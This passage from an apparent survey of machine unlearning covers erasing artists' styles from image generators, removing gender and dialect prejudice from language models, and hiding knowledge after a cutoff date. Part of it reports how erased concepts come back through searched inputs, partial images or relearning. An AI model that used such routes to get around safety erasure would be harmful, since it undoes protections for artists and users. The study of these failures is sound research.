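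"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-x on four modern artists and a manga series. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same artist. Genuine works by that artist averaged 3.85, genuine works by a similar artist 3.16, and the original model's imitations 3.21. Images generated after ESD-x was applied averaged 1.12. Two methods that steer away from the artist during generation, without changing the model's weights, averaged 2.00 and 2.22.

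The prompts in this study all named the artist, so the ratings don't measure what the model could still paint without the name. The 1.12 may also be too low, because ESD trains the model to avoid the artist's style, whereas a model that had never learned about the artist would probably treat the name like any unfamiliar word. The changes to a model's weights can also reveal which styles a developer erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) describes a method that identified them correctly 92% of the time when ESD had removed ten styles together, and every time in the other tests on styles.

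### Mapping Van Gogh onto "painting"

ESD specifies only what the model should avoid painting. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) describe a method, developed at about the same time, that also specifies a replacement, which they call an anchor. For Van Gogh the anchor is "painting", so a request for olive trees in his style should produce an ordinary painting of olive trees. Eldan and Russinovich did much the same for Harry Potter when they replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball".

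Let $c$ be a prompt that includes Van Gogh's name and $a$ the same prompt without it. The main part of the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t)\rVert\big],$$

where $x_t$ is an ordinary generated painting with noise added and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. Training treats the second prediction as fixed, so the Van Gogh prediction moves towards the ordinary one and not the other way round. A further term keeps the model's ordinary paintings as they were. The training set consists of 1,000 pictures that the model generates from 200 prompts, and the whole procedure takes about five minutes. Kumari and colleagues also tried the equivalent of gradient ascent, which gradually turned the pictures to noise and damaged related concepts.

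The method stopped the model from imitating Van Gogh, Claude Monet, Salvador Dalí and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski when prompts named them. But the model still produced Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title. A developer can remove the title as well, but only if they think of it. Kumari and colleagues also warned that anyone with the weights could reintroduce a removed style. Gandikota and colleagues had said that nobody could circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights.

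### Finding where the name takes effect

Many newer image generators use transformers, which consist of a series of similar blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that matter most for a given style. For each block, they measured how much a word $j$ adds to a patch $i$ of the picture:

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} A^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Big\rVert.$$

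The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which work in parallel. $A^h_{i,j}$ is the attention from the patch to the word in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the information from the word, and $W^h_o$ converts it into a change to the patch. The researchers averaged the results over patches, prompts and random starting points, then ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a prompt without the artist's name and gave the other blocks the full prompt.

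In PixArt-α, a generator with 28 blocks, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. Picasso's style required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. Detailed, heavily textured styles seemed to need more blocks than abstract ones, though this pattern came from asking GPT-4o to compare lists of artists.

Zarei and colleagues then applied a version of Kumari's method to the 30 artists whom PixArt-α imitated best, changing only five blocks for each. This removed the styles about as well as changing the whole model, did less damage to related styles, and used about 30% less memory. Five blocks were enough here, although withholding Van Gogh's name took twelve, perhaps because retrained blocks can counteract what the name does elsewhere. The ranking measures where the words "Van Gogh" influence the picture, which may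 not be where the model encodes how to paint swirling brushstrokes. Retraining five blocks could therefore succeed while leaving most of that ability in the model.

### Separate scores for the style, other styles and objects

Early studies of style removal mostly relied on example pictures. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test with three scores. It uses photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs and horses, each converted into 60 styles with a commercial photo editor. Zhang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results and trained a classifier to recognise the style and object in a picture. After a method removes a style, the first score is the share of pictures requested in that style that the classifier no longer assigns to it. The other two are the classifier's accuracy on the remaining styles and on objects.

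The table gives results, in per cent, for five of the nine methods tested. UCE uses a formula to edit the cross-attention weights, as ROME does to edit facts. SalUn trains the model to replace the target with a random concept, and EraseDiff treats removal and preservation as a constrained optimisation problem.

| Method | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
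| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| Anchor method | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 |

A model that chose among the 60 styles at random would score about 98.3% for removal, so ESD and UCE removed styles as well as one could ask. But with UCE, the classifier recognised the right object in fewer than half of the pictures, even though the model was meant to forget only a style. Two methods not in the table also scored below 50% on objects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that objects are harder to preserve than other styles, but this was true of only six of the nine methods. With ESD and EraseDiff, other styles were clearly harder to preserve.

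When the researchers removed several styles in a row, styles they had seemingly removed earlier came back. With UCE, the average of the two preservation scores also dropped from 81% to 29% after the second removal.

The scores are precise partly because the styles are artificial. The classifier was 98% accurate on pictures generated in these styles, but a similar classifier reached only 56.7% on generated pictures in the styles of real artworks. A photo filter can imitate Van Gogh's colours and brushwork, but not his choice of subject or the way he arranged a scene.

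### Comparisons from 2026

More recent tests on real painters show how the damage spreads. *GRACE* (2026) used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to score Stable Diffusion's pictures before and after ESD removed Van Gogh's style.

| Requested style | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 28.38 | 21.88 | −6.50 |
| Monet | 28.52 | 25.54 | −2.98 |
| Picasso | 28.79 | 26.16 | −2.63 |
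| Rembrandt | 28.75 | 26.72 | −2.03 |
| General prompts | 26.73 | 26.43 | −0.30 |

Monet's score fell almost half as much as Van Gogh's, while scores for general prompts hardly changed. Similarly, on UnlearnCanvas, ESD damaged other styles more than objects. *ForceForget* (2026) also shows that removing Van Gogh with ESD, the anchor method or either of two others strongly affected Picasso, although Kumari and colleagues had reported little effect on related styles.

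According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), ESD removes styles well but lowers picture quality, while two gentler methods preserve quality but sometimes fail to remove the style. Papers that introduce a method usually report that it avoids this trade-off. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), for instance, reports that its method preserved other styles and content better in every comparison on ten UnlearnCanvas styles, without making removal worse. These methods are hard to compare because researchers test them on different data and with different settings. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting twelve methods through a common test, but its published ranking covers nudity, not artists' styles.

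Some newer generators produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text. *Obliviate* (2026) tested removal on several of these and found that some existing methods left Van Gogh's swirling skies visible. It attributes the difficulty to style affecting every part of the image, whereas an object occupies only one area.

### Blocking a route or removing an ability

A model that no longer paints like Van Gogh on request may have lost the ability, or it may have lost only the connection between his name and his style. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which Gandikota co-authored, treats these as two kinds of erasure. In "guidance-based avoidance", a form of suppression, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but something else still can. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to generate the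 concept whatever the input.

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They used an automatic search to find other inputs that would bring the erased concept back. With ESD-x, a classifier recognised the erased object in 3.6% of pictures made from an ordinary prompt and 65.9% of those made from the inputs found by the search. With these inputs, the share reached 31.8% for ESD-u and stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent. These percentages leave out the three styles, but CLIP scores that included them also rose sharply for ESD-x and not for gradient ascent. The methods that erased concepts more thoroughly did more damage to concepts that should have survived, on which accuracy was 52.2% after gradient ascent and 71.3% after ESD-x.

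A method that withstood one test could fail another. One method withstood the search for other inputs, but when the researchers gave its model *Starry Night* with the middle missing, the model filled the gap with a recognisable continuation. In another test, the original model began a Van Gogh picture and a model with his style erased finished it. UCE's model finished it in his style even when the original had done only five of the 50 steps.

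The evidence from unfinished pictures is weaker than it looks, because a model that had never learned about Van Gogh might also have continued the swirls. The missing square was about a fifth of *Starry Night*, and the rest shows the brushwork. The search for other inputs has a similar weakness, since enough searching might produce something like Van Gogh from a model that had never seen his work. But the search would have the same chance of success on any such model, so the large gap between ESD-x and gradient ascent suggests that ESD-x left much of the ability in place.

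Relearning tests suggest the same. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that after ESD, prompts seemed unable to recover Van Gogh's style, while further training on a few examples restored it. But an image generator can learn a new subject from three to five pictures, so this test also needs the usual control, a model that never learned his style.

As with dangerous biology, any ability left after unlearning matters less if the developer keeps the weights private. A company that runs its own image service can stop most casual imitation by blocking prompts that name the painter, and can block painting titles and nicknames as it discovers them.

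### What Van Gogh shares with other painters

Removing the ability raises a harder question about which parts of the style are Van Gogh's own. He took broken brushwork from the Impressionists and strong outlines from Japanese prints, and the Expressionists took a great deal from him. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove that of Edvard Munch, who painted similar swirling skies, and whether removing Munch's should remove Van Gogh's. They conclude that current methods can't control this.

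One way to judge what unlearning Van Gogh's style should change is to compare the model with one retrained without his paintings. The retrained model should be able to paint night skies and imitate Munch, Monet and the Impressionists in general. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) checks that a model can still produce stars after unlearning Van Gogh. But the retrained model could learn something close to his style from his followers, as a language model could learn Hemingway's from his imitators.

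If a model is to keep thick paint, swirling lines, and strong blues and yellows individually, an unlearning method has to remove only their combination. UnlearnCanvas tests a simpler version of this problem, in which a method has to remove one object in one style, such as "dogs in Van Gogh style". ESD removed 91% of such combinations, but the model then produced other objects in the same style correctly only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles only 15% of the time. For the two methods where both of these accuracies stayed above 60%, fewer than half of the combinations were removed. A painter's style combines many more than two features, and a user who can't name the painter can still describe those features one by one.

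People don't agree on the boundaries of a style either. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, genuine works by a similar artist scored only 0.69 points below the artist's own. The UnlearnCanvas styles used in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* include Monet and Impressionism, as well as Picasso and Cubism. If removing Monet weakens Impressionism, this counts as damage in the test, although an art historian might consider some of it unavoidable. The test's styles are photo filters, so its "Monet" and "Impressionism" may have less in common than the real ones.

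Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) argue in *I-CARE* that researchers have too often looked for damage only in concepts they already considered similar to the target. They propose measuring how each removal affects every other concept in a test set, but their examples are people, dog breeds and scenes. A similar study of painters could show whether damage spreads to painters who are linked in art history, whose work looks similar, or whose names appear together in captions.

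### Music generators

There is much less evidence about musicians. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove about 500 tracks from MusicGen, a model that generates music from text. The tracks came from a stock-music library, so the experiment didn't test the removal of an artist's style. On a measure of distance from real recordings, where higher is worse, gradient ascent raised the score from 3.3 to only 3.9 for the tracks to be forgotten, but from 4.9 to 9.5 for music the model should still have handled well. Training on mismatched descriptions and tracks gave similar results. Kim and colleagues want musicians and copyright experts to help decide which features a model should lose, because the melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre that contribute to one musician's style are also used by others.

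## Removing social prejudice from a language model

A prejudice can affect a model's output without anyone asking for it, unlike Van Gogh's style, which a user has to request. It comes from a pattern across millions of sentences, none of which needs to state it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the phrase "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", probably because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected. Counting only such phrases would suggest that most nurses are men. A model trained on the same text still associates nurses with women, because it also learns from the other words that appear around "nurse". No developer could list the sentences responsible, so there is no obvious forget set. Deleting openly sexist remarks would probably leave most of the pattern in place.

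### Projecting gender out of word vectors

Researchers first tried to remove prejudice from word vectors, which older language software used to represent meaning. Each vector is a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. The differences between vectors also carry meaning, so adding and subtracting vectors can complete analogies. This method completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues automatically generated 150 analogies from 300-number vectors trained on Google News and asked ten Americans whether each one reflected a gender stereotype. For 29 of the analogies, at least five said yes.

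Their method for removing these stereotypes has three steps:

1. It subtracts the vectors in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and finds the direction $g$ that best captures these differences.
2. For each word $w$ that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", it removes the part of the vector that lies along $g$ and rescales the rest to length one:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

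3. It adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

The method preserves the gender of words that have one by definition, such as "queen", so it attempts to remove a prejudice rather than all knowledge of gender.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that prejudice could also link two neutral words. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After the change, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most strongly associated with softball, although "bookkeeper" still was.

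### What the projection leaves behind

An invented example with two coordinates shows how a stereotype can survive. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction, with positive numbers for female, and the second reflects everything else about how people use a word. Removing the gender direction sets the first coordinate to zero. (The example leaves out the rescaling, which wouldn't change any signs.)

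| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| captain | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| architect | (−0.4, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |

None of the four words now leans towards "he" or "she". But the two jobs stereotyped as female still have positive second coordinates and the other two have negative ones, so anyone can sort them correctly without using the gender direction.

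In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found the same thing in the real vectors. They took the 500 words with the strongest female bias and the 500 with the strongest male bias, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and sorted them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before the projection and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias of 98.3% of them before the projection and 88.9% after it.

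They ran the same tests on a method that trains new vectors and tries to confine gender to the last coordinate, which a developer can then delete. This resembles the later idea of confining biology to removable weights, but it worked badly here, as the classifier still classified 96.5% of the words correctly.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias. Software for sorting job applications could therefore still favour men by relying on words that are neutral by definition but more common in men's CVs. But Gonen and Goldberg's percentages probably overstate how much prejudice was left. The words with the strongest female bias included "breastfeeding" and "mums", which would have similar vectors even if nobody had ever written a sexist sentence. "Nurse" and "caregiver" are also similar for reasons unrelated to gender. The vectors could not be compared with ones trained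 on text without the prejudice, because no such text exists.

### When no linear classifier can recover an attribute

The example also shows why choosing a direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" isn't enough. *LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when an attribute such as gender is hidden from every linear classifier (one that predicts from a weighted sum of the coordinates). No linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training losses.

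One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, replacing a classifier's predictions for a group by their average never increases the expected loss. For a linear classifier, that average is its prediction for the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, this prediction is the same for everyone, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. The projected words in the table don't meet this condition, because the second coordinate averages 0.75 for the female-stereotyped jobs and −0.75 for the others.

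The method, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

Here $x$ is a vector and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes that part. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for an attribute with two groups.

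A nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute. Suppose that after the erasure one coordinate is always −3 or 3 for men and −1 or 1 for women, with each value equally likely. Both groups average zero, but squaring the coordinate gives 9 for every man and 1 for every woman. Even a simple cut-off that labels values above 2 "man" and the rest "woman" is right 75% of the time if the groups are equally large. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about rankings. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

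The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT and a classifier that predicts each person's profession. They measured bias as the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. LEACE equalises the average vectors for men and women overall but not within each profession, so a classifier can still treat male and female nurses differently.

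LEACE can also be applied at every layer of a language model, but the damage depends on how much the model needs the attribute. When the researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A general-purpose model needs gender less than grammar, but still needs it to choose the right pronouns. Unlike the method for word vectors, LEACE makes no exception for words such as "queen".

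### Judging a speaker by dialect

To remove prejudice, chatbot developers mostly rely on further training, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training removes racial prejudice or only teaches a model not to express it.

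They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge a speaker from recordings in two dialects. They used an existing dataset of 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets, not matched for meaning, gave similar results.

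The 12 models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

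GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", when prompts asked directly about African Americans, but only negative ones when given just the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which wasn't trained on human ratings, to see what effect that training had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison involves only one pair of models, but it fits the pattern of suppression.

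Hofmann and colleagues think this happens because developers train models to avoid the racism they recognise. Common sets of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri said companies were "playing whack-a-mole" with whatever critics had pointed out.

### The same prejudice in newer models

Later models show much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the same text was in African American English instead of standard English.

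| Judgement | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The 18-point difference in judgements of intelligence is stronger evidence of prejudice than the 77-point difference in judgements of professionalism. A model's answer that a text doesn't sound professional could reflect what employers conventionally expect rather than prejudice against the writer. Convention can't explain a lower judgement of the writer's intelligence in the same way. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts. Törnberg constructed them by applying features of the dialect systematically, so they may contain more of these features than most real writing does.

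In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name of the person described. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. But 18 rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant for only seven. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the form of discrimination that auditors check most often and left the others alone. Similarly, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when three models wrote about African Americans, they still relied on stereotypes about people's upbringing but expressed them in very positive terms.

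The problem extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared four kinds of English in prompts about choosing tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten models tested gave more negative adjectives to African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than to standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than the American standard when the prompt was about tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as race. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may exaggerate the features that models associate with each variety, even though two native speakers checked them.

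In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same tweets as Hofmann and colleagues but had three models rate them from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. For two of the models, naming the dialects in these comparisons widened the gap further. This conflicts with the earlier finding that models express more favourable views when the subject is explicit, so training may not have suppressed even open prejudice very well.

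They then tried to remove the prejudice from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half of the 12 traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

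### Unlearning stereotypes in ten languages

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) applied unlearning methods directly to stereotypes. It used Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and multiple-choice questions made from a collection of stereotypes about people from 178 countries. In one question, the model must complete "I know a person who is 'wealthy'. The person is" with Liberian, Algerian, South Korean, from the Cocos Islands, or unknown. The stereotyped answer is South Korean.

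The researchers trained the model to avoid the stereotyped answers and choose "unknown", using either NPO or gradient difference with an extra penalty for changing its answers to general questions. They did this in one language at a time and tested the result in English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. Unlearning in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages with both methods. Unlearning in other languages often carried over too, to varying degrees.

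Unlearning facts in one language affected other languages much less than unlearning stereotypes did. In a parallel experiment with two of TOFU's invented authors, unlearning in English with ordinary gradient difference reduced the probability of the right answers almost to zero in English. The probability fell to 25% of its earlier level in French, 50% in Russian and only 88% in Hindi. The model still answered in French afterwards that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. The paper's conclusion that unlearning is mostly confined to one language fits these results, but not its results for stereotypes.

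Farashah and colleagues suggest that the stereotypes carried over because the languages share internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to choose "unknown" whatever the question. That option appeared in the training and in every test, so this tendency would produce the same results as forgetting stereotypes in ten languages. The researchers report that without the extra penalty the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions, which shows how easily such a tendency develops. They could have checked for it by adding questions where "unknown" is wrong, such as the nationality of someone with a South Korean passport.

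Some of the change may also be damage to the model. After the stereotype training in English, the model became worse at predicting ordinary text in all ten languages, most of all in Japanese. Japanese was also the language in which neutral answers consistently rose a good deal, whichever language the researchers used for unlearning. The researchers did not test whether the model still applied the stereotypes when writing a story or assessing a job application. Their questions ask about nationality openly, and Hofmann and colleagues had already found that open prejudice is easier to suppress than hidden prejudice.

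### Knowing about a prejudice without applying it

Removing a prejudice completely might make a model worse at dealing with it. Hofmann and colleagues mention web pages that parody African American English. A model that didn't know the stereotypes behind these parodies could mistake them for ordinary speech, and would be of little use to a moderator. A model also can't explain why a magistrate in 1900 believed a gentleman over his housemaid unless it knows the values of the period. The finding that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate also suggests that keeping a model ignorant of such material doesn't always protect it.

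The usual reply is that a model can know about a prejudice without applying it, as a historian of racism does. The method for word vectors is a simple case. It uses the vectors' information about gender to find the direction to remove, and "queen" is still female afterwards. Hofmann and colleagues found that what a language model says about a group can differ widely from how it judges people from that group, although in their results the prejudice remained in the judgements. Törnberg's results for names show that training can even reverse one judgement while leaving related ones in place. Separating knowledge of a prejudice from its use therefore seems possible, but the attempt by Kondapally and colleagues shows how hard this is across different kinds of question.

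The usual standards for unlearning do not fit if the aim is to remove a model's prejudice but keep its knowledge of prejudice. A model retrained without any prejudiced text, supposing someone could identify it all, would also be unable to recognise prejudice. A relearning test would probably bring the prejudice back quickly, because the model is meant to keep the knowledge behind it. This quick return matters mainly if the developer releases the weights.

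A better test would check that a model's decision about a person stays the same when only the dialect or the name changes, including in kinds of decisions that its training didn't cover. It would also check that the model can explain what is insulting about a parody of the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tested part of the first requirement by moving from separate ratings to comparisons, and their model failed. None of these studies tested a model on both requirements.

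## Removing everything after a given date

Most books and newspapers carry a date, so "everything after 1913" seems to have a clearer boundary than a prejudice, whose source sentences nobody can list. It still covers more than a century of events, inventions, words and manners. Historians would like to question a model that contains knowledge of the English country house but not of the two world wars. Forecasters want to test such a model's predictions on past events, because testing them on future events means waiting for the results.

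### Lookahead bias

A forecasting test on past events is misleading if the model learned the outcomes in training. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, call this lookahead bias, where information about the future leaks from training into an analysis that should use only past information. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares surged in July 2020 on news of a loan to make drug ingredients. A model's training text probably included both the announcement and the next day's reports of the surge. If a forecaster shows the model the announcement and asks what the shares will do, the model may recall the surge instead of predicting it.

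Sarkar and Vafa tested for lookahead bias using outcomes that nobody should have been able to predict from the information supplied. They found evidence of it when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies and companies' risks from earnings calls.

Stopping a model from mentioning later events doesn't stop it from using its memory of them. For example, a prediction that Kodak's shares will rise after the announcement may depend entirely on that memory, even though it mentions no later event.

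### Telling a model to ignore later events

The approach that takes the fewest resources is to tell a model in the prompt that its knowledge ends on a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B with three sets of questions.

- The 675 factual questions ask about things that have changed. With a cutoff in 2022, for example, the US president is Joe Biden. The average success rate was 82.5%.
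- The 303 semantic questions ask what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" is the sound of a clock. The success rate was 70.0%.
- The 689 counterfactual questions ask about things that a later event disrupted. With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, since only someone who knew about Covid would expect them in 2021. The success rate was 19.2%.

Counterfactual questions are the closest to real forecasting, and on these the instruction failed about four times in five. The other two results may overstate how well it worked. A definition counted as a success if it was even slightly closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition was. A model that reworded its definitions at random might pass about half the time, so 70% is not very impressive.

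Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on the counterfactual questions. OpenAI's o3 scored about 51% and DeepSeek-R1 about 71%. But asking an ordinary model to reason can lower its accuracy. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction, and GPT-4o's rate of correct counterfactual answers fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect the reasoning brought up events from after the cutoff.

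Their own prompts require much less. The model first restates its cutoff in one sentence, then recalls relevant facts from before that date and gives their years. Using both steps raised the rate of correct counterfactual answers to 66.4% for GPT-4o and from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The choice of questions seems to matter even more than the prompt. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the counterfactual questions in Gao and colleagues' test and 57% in Asai and colleagues' version. The latter kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. None of the new prompts changed the result by as much as this difference between the tests.

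Asai and colleagues also wrote a test with 900 historical events. For each event, they set the cutoff zero to nine years earlier and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Their two steps raised Llama's average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was "no" every time, so a model that said "no" whenever the prompt mentioned a cutoff would have scored 100%. Adding events from before the cutoff would have exposed this shortcut.

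*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) used a stricter design and reached the conclusion in its title. It gave nine models 470 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before any of the answers were known. If the instruction worked, a model should do equally well on questions settled before and after its real cutoff, since it would answer both without knowing the outcome.

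### Training a model to respect a date

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the wording and position of a cutoff instruction affect how much later knowledge leaks into a model's answers. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" caused less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. The researchers concluded that models respond to the surface form of the instruction without checking whether each fact was available at the time.

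They therefore trained models to make that check. Given a question and a cutoff date, GPT-5.4 examined possible answers, explained which parts relied on later information, and gave a verdict. Two Qwen2.5 models then learned to produce the same explanations and verdicts. In use, these models answer without writing out the check.

The table shows leakage as a percentage. For questions about a single event, leakage is the share of answers that gave the true outcome. For encyclopedia-style descriptions, it is the share of claims that depended on later information.

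| Model | Single events | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before → after training | 76.8 → 0.8 | 21.8 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before → after training | 69.8 → 5.8 | 23.3 → 11.8 |

The single-event scores are hard to interpret because a correct forecast also counts as a leak. With a cutoff one day before the event, GPT-5.4 gave the true outcome 49.6% of the time, but a well-informed person might also have predicted some of those outcomes. For the same reason, the smaller Qwen model's rate of 0.8% may mean that it had mostly learned not to make predictions. The descriptions are a better test of whether a whole period has been removed, and on them the training eliminated only about a third to a half of the leakage.

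Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones. They fine-tune one small model on text to forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on text to keep. If $l_P$ is the large model's score for a possible next token, and $l_{\text{forget}}$ and $l_{\text{keep}}$ are the small models' scores, the new score is

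$$\hat l = l_P + \alpha\,(l_{\text{keep}} - l_{\text{forget}}).$$

Suppose "Covid" scores 12 in the large model, 9 in the small model trained on later text and 2 in the other small model. With $\alpha = 1$, its new score is $12 + 2 - 9 = 5$. This calculation resembles the reinforced-model formula for Harry Potter. In their financial experiments, Merchant and Levy targeted particular company mergers and the past performance of two airlines, so they haven't shown that the method can hide everything after a date.

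All these methods suppress later knowledge without erasing it. Prompts and score corrections leave the model's weights unchanged. Ding and colleagues change the weights, but they train the model to apply a check when the prompt contains a date. If the prompt has no date, the model should still be able to describe Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.

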